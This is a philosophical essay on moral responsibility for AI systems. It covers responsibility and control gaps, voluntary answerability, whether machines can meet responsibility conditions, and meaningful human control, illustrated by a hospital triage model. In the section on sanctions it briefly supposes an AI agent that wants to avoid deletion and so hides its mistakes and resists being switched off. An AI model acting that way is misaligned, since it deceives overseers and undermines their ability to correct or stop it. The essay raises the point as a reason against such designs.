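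On this justification, AI systems pose a new problem, which Vallor and Vierkant call the vulnerability gap. Blame changes people partly because it can hurt them. Software can't be hurt, and the people who build and run it seldom have to face those it harms. Tigard could reply that this is a reason to change the practices, as his view allows. For example, a hospital could require the managers who bought a model to meet the families of patients it harmed. Such meetings would also help satisfy the second part of the tracing condition, which requires someone to understand that others may rightly blame them.

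*Responsibility gaps and technology* traces such disagreements to an older one about the "reactive attitudes", such as resentment and gratitude. In its account, the dispute is over whether practices of resentment and blame make people responsible or must fit independent facts about who is responsible. Someone who takes the first view has more room to adjust the practices for AI.

### From responsibility gaps to control gaps

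Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, think the very idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define it as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but nobody can blame any human for it. Their argument, slightly shortened, is:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
2. If there is a reason to do something, it is possible to do it.
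3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone.
4. A responsibility gap would require blame to be fitting and impossible at once.
5. So there can't be any responsibility gaps.

Step 2 is related to the principle that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. The argument works against Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's own definition of a responsibility gap, at least for machines that can't take the blame themselves, but not against Himmelreich's, which relies on a comparison with humans. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this comparison an anthropomorphic mistake. They argue that a machine without moral agency is more like a young child, and that nobody thinks there is a gap when a child isn't to blame.

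The comparison with children is fair, but it doesn't excuse the adults. If a hospital let a six-year-old rank its patients, people would ask who had put the child there. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would agree, because they think philosophers often overlook indirect blame. Someone who sabotages a car may be to blame for the crash even though another person was driving. Similarly, a machine's designers, manufacturers and regulators, whom they call its enablers, can be to blame for harm it does later and far away.

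They worry about a control gap, an idea they first published in 2023. An agent has a control gap if its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have, or should at least imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them, much like Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control. A drunk driver has a control gap, even if he gets home safely, because he exposes others to an unacceptable risk. A careful, sober driver who crashes because the sun gets in her eyes may do as much damage as a drunk one, but the risk she posed was acceptable and she isn't to blame.

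Enablers have a duty to make sure their machines have no control gaps, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list four ways to do so. Enablers can turn the machine into a moral agent, give its operators meaningful human control, add safety barriers, or restrict where and how people use it. The first two increase control, while the other two reduce the risk so that less control is enough.

The design conditions of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore still apply, but their purpose is now safety. A model should respond to the relevant reasons because it is dangerous otherwise, and someone should understand it so that they can step in. This changes less than it may seem to, because tracing was always partly about prevention. One important consequence is that a hospital could do without a person who satisfies the tracing condition if safety barriers alone made the risk acceptable. Santoni de Sio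 and van den Hoven would not allow that.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that this approach would permit the use of a machine as soon as it made fewer mistakes than humans. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that the standard for machines may well be higher, because people might forgive flaws that are part of being human but not similar flaws in a product. Their reply answers the objection but leaves open how much risk is acceptable, which is what a hospital and its regulator would argue about in practice.

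Another difficulty is how victims can make sense of what happened to them when nobody is responsible. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* raises this question and gives the reactive attitudes an important role in answering it. Closing a control gap protects future patients but doesn't help the family of a patient already harmed understand whether they have anyone to resent. Veluwenkamp has since changed his approach somewhat. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), he calls the concept of a responsibility gap defective but wants to replace it with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

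### Taking responsibility by choice

Kiener (2025) is more concerned about victims. He thinks people can sometimes close a gap just by taking responsibility. He regards this as a normative power, which is an ability to create duties or permissions by communicating the intention to do so. Promising is the most familiar example.

Kiener builds on David Owens's account of promises. Owens thinks promises bind because people have an interest in controlling what others owe them, and others have an interest in being able to give them that control. Kiener finds similar interests after a harm. Victims want someone to owe them an explanation, which they can then insist on or waive, and those involved may want to be able to offer it. If nobody is already answerable, only a voluntary act can satisfy these interests. Kiener concludes that people can make themselves answerable by choosing to, even after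 the harm.

Champagne and Tonkens proposed that a military commander accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever her autonomous weapons do. Kiener objects that accepting blame can't make her blameworthy, because blame requires fault. If she is at fault, others can blame her whether or not she accepted it. An obligation to explain is different because it doesn't imply that she did anything wrong.

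Kiener limits the power to take responsibility to people involved in developing or using the system. A stranger who offered to answer for the patient's death would probably insult the family. Kiener thinks the power is most valuable for those who were close to the harm or contributed a lot to it.

The obvious weakness is that there might be no volunteers. Kiener admits this, but points out that employers can make answerability a condition of a job, which is fairer than making someone accept punishment regardless of fault. A hospital that did this would help satisfy the second part of the tracing condition. The first part would still matter, because a manager who has agreed to explain a model's mistakes can explain very little without understanding the model.

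### The verdicts on the triage case

Danaher's argument doesn't excuse anyone for the patient's death. The choice wasn't tragic, since a competent nurse with enough time would have moved him up. The model also wasn't reliable enough to delegate to. The verdict might be different if two patients had needed the last bed equally badly and a well-tested model had picked one of them.

In Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's view, there was a control gap from the day the hospital put the model into use with 200 rankings a shift, and there would have been one even if no patient had died. The engineers and managers are indirectly to blame unless they have an excuse. The nurse probably has one, because she didn't set her own workload. Tigard's view would likewise let people hold the vendor and the hospital to account and demand improvements from both, much as they would from the owner of a dog that had bitten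 someone.

The views differ more if the vendor and the hospital had taken every reasonable precaution. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would then regard the death as an accident, like the sober driver's crash. On Königs's view, the hospital needn't be troubled that no one is to blame, provided it compensated the family and learned what it could. Kiener would agree that nobody was to blame, but would say that the manager who bought the model could still go to the daughter and make herself answerable for the death. She would then owe the daughter an explanation of why her father had to wait.

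## Whether a machine can meet the conditions for responsibility

Kiener's manager answers for a model that can't answer for itself. Whether any machine could is a puzzle even for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who borrowed the standard of guidance control to keep responsibility with people. Guidance control requires only a reasons-responsive mechanism that is the agent's own, so an AI system that had one would be responsible by that standard.

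*Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) takes roughly the view that no existing machine meets the conditions for responsibility and only humans are responsible for what today's systems do, but that this could change. Others think a machine could never be responsible, however capable it became.

### Guidance control applied to software

The triage model isn't reasons-responsive in the required way, because nobody can give it a moral reason. A nurse can't tell it that a patient is frightened or has waited six hours because of a clerk's mistake. Making the model more medically accurate wouldn't change that.

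The AI agent that might replace it is a harder case. Suppose the agent runs on a large language model, so that staff can give it any reason they can put into words. If a nurse writes that a man with dementia has been waiting alone all morning, the agent might move him up the queue and explain why. One such response would be enough for weak reactivity. Regular receptivity is more demanding, and only testing can show whether the agent has it.

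The agent most clearly falls short on ownership, which requires it to believe, with good reason, that it is a fair target for other people's reactions. A language model can easily write that it is responsible for a ranking, but this is poor evidence that it believes so if its developer trained it to write such things.

It is also unclear what evidence would support the belief. A child learns that she is a fair target because people scold her, thank her and ask why she did things. But when Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer, a tribunal held the airline responsible rather than the chatbot. From cases like this, a well-informed AI agent might conclude that it is not a fair target.

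The ownership condition is circular, because agents come to own their decisions partly by being held responsible, and people don't hold machines responsible partly because machines fail such conditions. Children overcome this problem because adults treat them as slightly more responsible than they are, and the children become more responsible as a result. People could try this with machines. A lack of ownership counts against today's systems being responsible, but it doesn't show that a machine could never own its decisions.

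### How well language models notice moral reasons

Researchers have mostly tested moral competence, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes from moral agency. Competence is the capacity to identify and evaluate morally relevant considerations and reach suitable judgments, while agency is the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for what one does. Competence is therefore close to receptivity, and a system could be highly competent without being responsible for anything.

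*Discerning What Matters* (2025) compared language models with ordinary people and professional philosophers in two experiments. The models did well on existing ethical scenarios, in which the morally relevant facts are easy to spot, but worse on new scenarios that surrounded those facts with irrelevant details. This matters for hospitals, where patients' accounts reach the triage desk unedited.

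Results for newer models are more encouraging. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested eight of them, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,000 short moral cases. They added five kinds of noise: a positive, negative or neutral story before the case, irrelevant details inside it, or an unrelated chat before it. Each model listed the morally relevant features of the clean and noisy versions.

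The researchers then used another model to turn each feature into a vector, a set of numbers representing its meaning. They matched each feature with the closest one in the other list and averaged the similarity scores, which can't exceed 1. Lists for unrelated cases averaged between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model. Clean and noisy lists for the same case averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. Noise often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what they were about. A much smaller model did far worse, so the test can detect failure.

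The test measures whether a model's answers are stable, not whether they are right. Kilov and colleagues point out that a model with one stock answer for everything would look perfectly stable. The eight models probably weren't doing this, because they gave noticeably different answers to unrelated cases. But a model could still overlook the same important fact every time, such as that a patient can't speak for himself. The 2025 experiments compared models with people, whereas the 2026 test compared each model with itself, so the better result may be due to the different comparison as well as to better models.

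Another benchmark scored models' moral analyses against human-written rubrics, and even the best models did surprisingly badly. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) attributes part of this to the rubrics, which gave no credit for some reasonable points. Rubrics written by frontier models captured 83–89% of the considerations in the human-written ones. This is good evidence that the models can find relevant facts and see why they matter. It is weaker evidence that they can weigh conflicting considerations or recommend a sensible action.

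*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) offers more reason to doubt that models act on the reasons they give. It sorted 13 models' explanations of their choices in moral dilemmas by stage of moral development, from self-interest up to universal principles. Regardless of size, the models overwhelmingly used the language of the two highest stages, which is roughly the reverse of the pattern in people. In some models, the justification did not match the chosen action, so an agent of this kind might appeal to a patient's dignity and still put him at the bottom of the list.

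Julia Haas and colleagues call the general worry the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. A model can also answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints. The hospital's agent might tell one family that the sickest patient goes first and another that the youngest does, and give fluent reasons both times.

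Looking inside a model helps only a little in judging whether it meets the conditions for responsibility. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) studies how models represent moral distinctions internally. It builds on an earlier finding that a simple classifier can detect moral content from the first layer of OLMo-2, a language model. But a model can contain information that doesn't affect its behavior.

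On this evidence, current language models come fairly close to regular receptivity, at least in written cases. It is much less certain that they reliably act on what they notice. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) adds that a system may represent one action as better and still lack the control to take it. For instance, an agent that can only output a rank can't fetch a doctor, even if it can tell that the patient needs one.

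### Hakli and Mäkelä on engineered values

Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, argue that the machine wouldn't be responsible even if engineers fixed all of this. Sceptics usually name a capacity that robots lack, and roboticists reply that they will build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this reply by granting the robot every capacity in advance, including consciousness, emotions and critical reflection on its own values. They object to how the robot got these capacities.

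The philosopher Alfred Mele imagines two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has thought carefully about her life and values many things above philosophy. Their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly give Beth Ann's values and erase any that compete with them. Beth now works like Ann, and when she reflects on her new life, she approves of it. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't, although their minds are alike in every relevant respect. If he is right, autonomy depends partly on a person's history.

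Applied to robots, the argument is roughly this:

1. An agent is responsible only if it is autonomous.
2. An agent isn't autonomous with respect to values that it can't shed and didn't arrange to have.
3. Every robot has some values like this, because without a built-in objective it would do nothing, not even learn.
4. So a robot isn't responsible for actions that are rooted in those values.

If this argument works, it rules out responsible machines in principle. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), also by Hakli and Mäkelä, adds that if robots can't be moral agents, they can't be partly responsible either. The hospital's new agent would then be no more to blame for a death than the old triage model.

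The standard reply is that genes and upbringing shape people too. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that they object only to outside influence that resembles manipulation. But their second premise doesn't separate manipulation from other outside influence. Nobody arranges to feel hunger or to want company, and nobody can shed these desires at will. Hakli and Mäkelä also accept that the source of a compelled value need not be an agent, so evolution could be a source. By their premise, much of what people do is rooted in compelled values as well.

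A robot also differs from Beth because her brainwashers overrode values she already had, while a new robot has none to override. According to Gudmunsen's *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), this difference matters to Fischer, who helped develop guidance control. Fischer thinks a man isn't responsible if neuroscientists manipulate him as an adult, but can be if they programmed him at the start of his life, since the mechanism is still his own. Fischer therefore has no reason to exclude a machine just because somebody designed it.

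Mele thinks compatibilists should accept that a designed agent can be responsible. He has also written about "instant agents", imaginary beings without the usual history, and about how children first become responsible. A child's first responsible act presumably comes from values she didn't choose. If so, responsibility can't always require having chosen one's values.

*Artificial Moral Agency* offers a better way to distinguish design from upbringing. On its account, an agent isn't responsible for an action if the action's causal source is something another agent did. The causal source is roughly the cause with the strongest and most reliable connection to the action. Only another agent's action can remove responsibility in this way, because a distracted driver who crashes at a pothole is still responsible, even if the pothole did more to cause the crash. Parents influence a child, but her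 own decisions, her evolved desires and chance usually explain more of what she does, though a child raised in a cult may be an exception.

Most artificial agents have no similar protection from their designers' influence. But designers could make an agent whose actions did not originate in its design. Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, concludes that designed agents could be responsible under all mainstream theories, though more easily under some than others.

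The design argument therefore works best as a claim about degree, that a machine is excused to the extent that its makers determined what it would do. If the vendor trained the hospital's agent to clear the queue at any cost, a resulting death is the vendor's doing. If the agent arrived at that policy in a way nobody could have foreseen, the vendor's choices explain less of it. So the argument is weakest in the cases that worried Matthias. But unpredictability alone doesn't make the agent responsible, since a faulty thermostat can also be unpredictable.

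### Revising one's own goals

In the international relations paper *AI and the future of IR*, Erskine (2024) says that to be responsible, a machine would need "reflexive autonomy", the ability to evaluate and revise the code that guides it and to act on reasons of its own. Being designed would not in itself rule this out. The Phalanx, a naval weapon that finds, tracks and fires at targets by itself, is autonomous only in a much weaker sense. Erskine thinks no present machine has reflexive autonomy and takes no position on whether one ever could.

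This condition should presumably require that an agent can change a goal because it sees a good reason to. Taken literally, it isn't quite right, since a program could rewrite its code for no reason and humans can't rewrite their own neurons. Hakli and Mäkelä imagine a tyrannical soldier's son who becomes a mercenary, starts to doubt what he is doing, and ends up a peace activist. They wonder whether anyone could imagine this story about a robot. It is easier to imagine now than in 2016, since a language model can at least criticise the goal a user gives it. But unless someone stores that criticism or trains the model on it, the model starts the next conversation without it.

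An agent can meet the conditions for responsibility without being perfect. Erskine, following Onora O'Neill, notes that people count as moral agents even though their rationality, understanding and independence are limited. Institutions can also qualify, partly because they review their own conduct and change their rules.

A hospital might not want a machine that met Erskine's condition, because the machine might decide to stop putting urgent patients first. Like the suspended nurse, an agent could accept correction and still be responsible, but one that can't revise its basic goals at all lacks part of what Erskine requires. As long as nobody can reliably check a machine's values, safety may be a reason to keep its basic goals fixed.

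### Nothing to lose

Even a machine with its own goals might be a poor target for punishment. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that anyone in a system of accountability has to respond to its penalties. Human officials do so because they can suffer, don't want to spend part of a limited life in prison, and care about their careers.

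Ordinary software has no such stakes. If the hospital deletes its agent after a patient's death, an identical copy may still be working in the next ward. The hospital could also restore last week's version or edit the agent to rank patients differently, but these changes would repair the agent rather than punish it.

Schmitz and Bryson want public bodies to maintain clear human lines of accountability, and they think arrangements that let responsibility disappear result from design decisions. This is a strong case against letting an AI agent replace an official who answers to the public. But it doesn't show that the agent couldn't deserve blame, because someone can deserve blame even when no court can hold him to account, as when a murderer confesses on his deathbed.

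Robert Sparrow's version of the argument is harder to answer with a counterexample. As Hakli and Mäkelä summarise it, holding someone responsible requires that we can at least conceive of rewarding and punishing them, and robots can't be punished because they can't suffer. The dying murderer doesn't refute this, because he could have been punished if the police had caught him earlier. Companies are a better counterexample because people blame and fine them, though Sparrow could reply that a fine still hurts people, such as shareholders.

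According to Erskine, a drawback of punishing institutions is that it can harm their innocent members, as sanctions against a state can harm citizens who did nothing wrong. A machine has no members to harm, although switching it off could hurt people who depend on it.

The sanctions argument doesn't exclude machines in principle, because engineers could give an agent one lasting identity and something it wanted to keep. But an agent that badly wanted to avoid deletion would have a motive to hide its mistakes and resist being switched off. A hospital seems to have little reason to take that risk just to have a machine it could punish.

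Copying and resetting are a more serious problem for answerability. If the hospital resets its agent after a death, the restored version can read the log and offer the daughter an explanation. But like an outside investigator, it would have to infer the reasons for the ranking and may get them wrong. Better records would help, but its explanation would still be a guess rather than the original agent's own account. An answerable agent would probably need a reliable memory of its reasons, which engineers may be able to build.

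### Responding to reasons and grasping them

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that responsibility requires an agent to have commitments. Keshet holds that an agent can have commitments only if its mental states mean something to the agent itself and it can regard its actions as its own. In Keshet's view, models built on the transformer, the standard design for language models, meet neither condition.

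Keshet compares language models to a thermometer. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is broken, not mistaken, because its reading means something only to the people who look at it. A language model calculates probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) and often picks one partly by chance. This random element doesn't amount to choice, and Keshet thinks that letting a model write out its reasoning first just produces more tokens in the same way.

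Keshet is right that a random draw isn't a decision, but defenders of responsible machines can locate the agent's responsiveness in whatever makes some answers much more probable than others. A description of a nurse's neurons would also leave out her reasons, and nobody concludes that she has none. Keshet also points out that training rewards a model for predicting text, not for understanding it, but evolution rewarded reproduction, and people came to understand morality anyway.

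The problem of grounding is harder to dismiss. A model trained only on text learns how words relate to other words, but may have no access to the pain and fear that some of them describe. Models that also process images and sound have a wider connection to the world, but Keshet cites studies in which they still relied too heavily on text. An agent that could see a patient's face and hear him breathe would be better placed than one that only read his form, if it used what it saw and heard.

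These arguments don't rule out responsibility for every possible machine. Keshet's conclusion covers transformer-based systems, and the paper allows that a physical system could have states that mean something to it. The argument is a reason to doubt that today's language models understand what they write, but a different kind of system would need its own assessment.

Understanding a rule usually differs in some practical way from memorising it. A trainee who has only memorised a rule for recognising heart attacks won't know what to do when a patient has one without chest pain. Researchers can therefore test for understanding, at least in part, by hiding the relevant facts among other details or by checking whether a model's actions fit its reasons. If a machine passed every such test, both on paper and in the ward, a sceptic's main remaining objection would be that it lacked consciousness.

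### Whether consciousness is needed

Erskine thinks moral agency doesn't require consciousness, because institutions can be moral agents without consciousness or emotions. List takes the same view, and Gudmunsen's conditions for moral agency don't include consciousness either. Hakli and Mäkelä report an opposing view from Raffaele Rodogno, who holds that understanding moral wrongness partly consists in having justified moral feelings.

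Institutions are an imperfect comparison here too, because they have conscious members. Hakli and Mäkelä go further and doubt that companies are responsible in their own right, because a company's members control what it values and does. This view would make it hard to blame a company itself for a sunken ferry, but it shows that List and Erskine can't take institutional responsibility for granted when they argue about machines.

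The answer may depend on what people want from the agent they hold responsible. An agent without feelings could give the daughter its reasons, accept that they were bad, and rank later patients differently. That would meet much of the demand for answerability. If she also wants it to feel how serious its actions were, the agent must be conscious. This requirement would exclude machines in principle only if no machine could be conscious, which remains an open question.

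Porter expects any change to be modest. Future systems might learn to act out of real regard for others, and Porter thinks this would be enough to give them a minimal share of responsibility, much as a human delegate sometimes shares responsibility with whoever gave her the task. Even if the hospital's agent were one day partly to blame for a death, the managers would still have to explain to the daughter why they had trusted it with the queue.

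## Whether responsibility can be stated as design conditions

Managers who will have to answer for an AI system want to know in advance what requirements it must meet. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote their two conditions for this purpose, so that designers could build to them. But the tracking condition requires a system to respond sufficiently to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and the 2018 paper leaves all three terms to be settled case by case. An engineer building a triage model would still have to ask how responsive the model must be, which reasons it must respond to, and whose reasons they are.

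This is sensible up to a point, since a car and a hospital have different requirements. But if people have to settle the hardest moral questions before they can apply the condition, it may only remind them to write a specification rather than provide one, which casts doubt on the whole project. A more radical doubt is that nobody can specify responsibility for another person at all.

### The unlawful commander

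The paper requires the reasons a system tracks to be human, but it doesn't specify whose they must be. A system may ignore its operator and still be under meaningful human control if it tracks the relevant reasons of a designer, a legislator or someone else along the chain. At the hospital, the nurse wants the sickest patients to go first, the managers want to keep the average wait down, and each patient wants to be seen soon. A model could serve one of these aims and frustrate the others. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the tracking condition may still disagree about whether a system meets it, because they disagree about which norms the system should follow.

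In one of the paper's examples, a commander knows that her autonomous weapon can't comply with the laws of war, but she uses it for an unlawful attack and gets the military advantage she wanted. According to the paper, the case meets both conditions. It satisfies tracing because the commander understands the weapon and can expect others to blame her. It satisfies tracking because the weapon responds to her reasons, although they are the wrong ones, and to the features of the battlefield that matter to her.

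She is certainly responsible for the attack. The claim about tracking is harder to accept, because the condition requires the weapon to respond to the *moral* reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. These surely include the lives of civilians, which the weapon can't respond to. Elsewhere in the paper, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with critics that current autonomous weapons are likely to fail the tracking condition, partly because they can't follow the reasoning that international law requires. So the same defect makes a weapon fail the condition when its commander is law-abiding but not when she is a criminal, which apparently means that a commander could bring her weapon under control by caring less about civilians.

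The paper warns that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad goals, but that warning doesn't explain why a bad goal should count as a relevant moral reason.

A better defence of their verdict is to consider the commander and the weapon together. She could have seen the law as a reason not to attack, and if she had acted on it, she would not have launched the weapon. Together they could therefore respond to moral reasons, even though the weapon alone could not. Guidance control requires roughly the same of any wrongdoer, who must have been able to respond to good reasons but need not have done so.

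This makes tracking too easy to satisfy. The hospital's managers could have declined to buy the triage model, so they and the model, taken together, could also respond to moral reasons. The important difference is that the commander knew what her weapon couldn't do, while the managers didn't know which patients their model would miss. But the tracing condition covers that kind of knowledge, so tracing alone seems to make the commander responsible.

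### Good reasons and actual reasons

Veluwenkamp (2022) found an ambiguity in the word "reason" that helps explain this problem. A *motivating* reason is the reason for which someone acts, and on an influential account it consists of a belief and a desire. A *normative* reason is a fact that actually counts in favour of acting. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one.

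Researchers who tried to make the tracking condition usable for engineers mostly wrote about intentions, plans and goals, which are closer to motivating reasons than to normative ones. Veluwenkamp thinks this was a mistake. A drug addict with an irresistible craving acts on a motivating reason, since she wants the high and believes the drug will provide it. She lacks control because she can't act on the good reasons to stop. Theories that excuse her, such as Fischer and Ravizza's, must therefore be about normative reasons. If meaningful human control gets its appeal from those theories, it must be about normative reasons too.

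The triage case supports him. The nurse believed the patient could wait, so a model that faithfully tracked her beliefs would have kept the patient waiting, when he needed one that responded to his heart attack.

On Veluwenkamp's reading, the unlawful commander's weapon fails the tracking condition because it can't respond to the normative reasons against the attack. The commander is still fully responsible for the attack, so tracking isn't necessary for someone to be to blame, though it may be necessary for a system to be safe or decent.

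Reasons internalists could resist this, because they think a person's normative reasons always depend in some way on her motivations. A strict internalist might say that a commander who cares nothing for civilians has no reason to spare them, so her weapon responded to all the reasons she had. Veluwenkamp points out that many people find this hard to accept. Other internalists avoid it by appealing to what people would want under ideal conditions, but then the commander presumably does have a reason to spare civilians, and her weapon failed to respond to it.

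A different worry is that machines that track only good reasons would interfere too much with people's choices. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, imagines a gambling addict who tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. It's a terrible decision, but Kozlovski doubts that the car should refuse. Veluwenkamp could reply that the passenger's right to make his own decisions is a normative reason to drive him there. That seems correct, but designers would still have to decide how much weight to give this right against the child's interests, and they can't work that out from the distinction between kinds of reason.

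### Reasons that everyone shares

Some supporters of meaningful human control hoped that tracking would also help to identify who is responsible. The idea is that people control a system if it responds to their reasons, even if they are far away from what it does, and so they are the ones who should answer for it. Veluwenkamp argues that this commits them to a controversial view in ethics:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
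2. The tracking condition plays an important role in this.
3. If all normative reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition can't play that role.
4. So the account is incompatible with any moral theory on which all normative reasons are agent-neutral.

An agent-neutral reason is one that everyone has. If I should visit a woman in hospital because she is my mother, my reason is agent-relative, since it doesn't apply to people who aren't her children. If I should visit her because it would produce happiness, my reason is agent-neutral, and visiting a stranger would be just as good if it made the stranger equally happy. According to classical utilitarianism, all moral reasons are agent-neutral.

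For a utilitarian, then, the patient's heart attack gave the nurse, the engineers, the managers and anyone passing through the waiting room the same reason to want him seen first. The model's failure to respond to that reason shows that something went wrong, but not who should answer for it, because they all shared the reason equally.

Veluwenkamp describes three responses open to supporters of the account. They could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but then they would have to reject many versions of consequentialism. They could go back to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but then they couldn't rely on theories like Fischer and Ravizza's for support. The third option, which he finds the most plausible, is to give up the second premise and let the tracing condition alone determine who is responsible.

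A defender of tracking might answer that people's roles give them particular duties even when they share the underlying reasons. But Veluwenkamp's preferred option is still attractive, because it also gives the right result for the commander. It would make an engineer's job clearer too, because tracking would be a standard for how the whole system should behave, and tracing for what the people around it must know and expect.

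### Proximal and distal reasons

Designers who know that they should track good reasons still need to know what to do when those reasons conflict. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed a scale that orders reasons by how closely they bear on what a system does. Their main example is a dual-mode car, which either a person or its software can drive. In a passage Veluwenkamp quotes, such a car steers right. The driver might want this because she intends to leave the motorway, wants to get home, plans to go to bed early, or hopes to do well in her job.

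The intention to steer right is a proximal reason, since it is simple and close to the action. The plan to get home safely is more distal, since it is more complex and affects the steering only through many smaller intentions. Laws and social norms are more distal still, and they usually come from people outside the car.

The scale helps explain accidents. In 2016 a driver died when his car, which was driving itself, mistook a large white truck for part of the sky. A car like this responds very well to its driver's proximal reasons, because it brakes when he presses the brake pedal. But he also had a distal reason, to arrive alive, which the car couldn't respond to once he had stopped paying attention. A car that detected his inattention and pulled over would have tracked his reasons better. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes give people more control.

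They also suggest a simple rule that a car could follow:

1. Respond to a proximal reason if and only if it doesn't conflict with a more distal one.
2. Among the reasons that pass this test, respond to the most proximal.

Kozlovski retells their example of Lucy, who wants to drive home herself. The car lets her, because driving manually doesn't yet conflict with anything more distal. Then an obstruction appears in the road and she doesn't slow down. Her wish to keep driving now conflicts with her more distal wish to get home safely, so the car takes over and avoids a crash.

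The rule works for Lucy because safety happens to be the more distal reason. But a reason's distance from an action has little to do with its importance. Suppose the hospital has a long-standing policy of keeping the average wait under two hours, and the triage system applies the rule. When a man turns grey, a nurse wants to move him up the queue at once, although this would delay six patients with minor injuries. Her reason is proximal and the policy is distal, so the system would override her, and the man might die.

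Mecacci and Santoni de Sio would not defend this result. They offered the rule only as an illustration, and they say that reasonable people can disagree about which reasons a system should track. Their scale helps designers notice that a legislator, a manager and a driver may all have reasons relevant to the same steering decision, but someone still has to decide which reasons should take priority.

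### When reasons don't settle the matter

Sometimes even the best judge couldn't say which reason should take priority. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination" and borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone has to choose between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist. Neither career is better, but they aren't exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the choice, and for most people torn between the two it wouldn't.

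Kozlovski argues that nobody working on the tracking condition has dealt with such cases. Normative reasons are often the ones that fail to settle a choice. Kozlovski thinks that to give each reason a value on a proximity scale, designers would have to invent a unit of measurement. It would be absurd, for example, for an officer facing a mutiny over unpaid wages to score justice, deterrence and reconciliation and then calculate the ideal punishment.

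The criticism of the scale is a little unfair, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio meant only the relative position of reasons to matter, and an ordering doesn't need a unit. But the officer still can't use an ordering of reasons by distance to decide what to do, for the same reason that it couldn't help the man who had turned grey.

Underdetermination is less of a problem for tracking than Kozlovski suggests. A system could satisfy tracking by never choosing an option that the reasons rule out. If two patients have equally serious but very different conditions, a system that puts either first has responded to the reasons as well as anyone could.

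Cases where the reasons favour neither option are a bigger problem for answerability. Kozlovski describes a doctor who gives an organ to one of two patients because an AI system recommended it. If the reasons favoured neither patient, she can't adequately explain the choice by citing the recipient's age or number of children, because there were also good reasons to choose the other patient. She would need to know how the system broke the tie. Some theorists want AI systems to make no recommendation in such cases, which is honest but could make the systems much less useful if the cases are common.

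A hospital could instead choose a tie-breaking rule in advance, such as treating whoever arrived first. The doctor could then tell the second patient's family that both patients had a strong claim and that the hospital had decided beforehand how to choose between them. This would be a real explanation, based on a decision people had made. Kozlovski mentions a similar idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who thinks that when the existing reasons don't settle a choice, a person can create a new reason by committing to one of the options. The hospital's staff would have to make that commitment, though a machine could then apply it.

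### Four properties for engineers

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, tried to turn both conditions into something engineers could use. The team, which included van den Hoven and Veluwenkamp, proposed that a system under meaningful human control has four properties:

1. It has an explicit "moral operational design domain" and stays within it. Carmakers already specify the roads and conditions in which a car's software *can* drive. The moral version adds where and how the system *ought* to operate. A hammer can injure someone, for example, but that isn't an acceptable use of it.
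2. The people and the software have compatible representations of the task, of their roles and of one another's limits. A car is dangerous if the driver believes that the software is in charge while the software is relying on the driver.
3. The relevant people have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
4. There are explicit links between what the software does and the decisions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Someone who makes a morally important decision should know that she is responsible for it, and investigators should be able to work back from an outcome to the decisions that led to it.

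The third property comes with a simple formula, which the team took from earlier research on human-machine systems. For each person,

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility.

People should have authority only over tasks they can perform, and responsibility only for tasks they have authority over. Performing a task takes time and information as well as skill. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a manager who has the final say on whom to hire but merely signs off on an AI system's recommendations, and so exercises no real control.

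The triage hospital lacked all four properties to some degree:

| Property | What the hospital needed | What it had |
|---|---|---|
| Moral domain | A list of patients the model must not rank without a doctor | A model that ranked everyone |
| Compatible representations | Nurses who knew what the model missed, and a system designed around how fast nurses can work | A nurse who overrated the model, and engineers who overrated her checks |
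| Ability and authority | Enough time and information to overrule a bad ranking | Authority over every ranking, but little time or information for using it |
| Explicit links | Records of who chose the training data, approved the model and set the shifts | Possibly little more than a record that the nurse had confirmed the ranking |

The table would have been useful before the patient arrived. Each gap suggests something the vendor or hospital could have done, and an auditor could check most of these without a theory of moral responsibility. The last row is especially valuable. A computer automatically records a nurse's click, but nobody will be able to find the engineer who left unusual heart attacks out of the training data unless the vendor records such choices. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition did.

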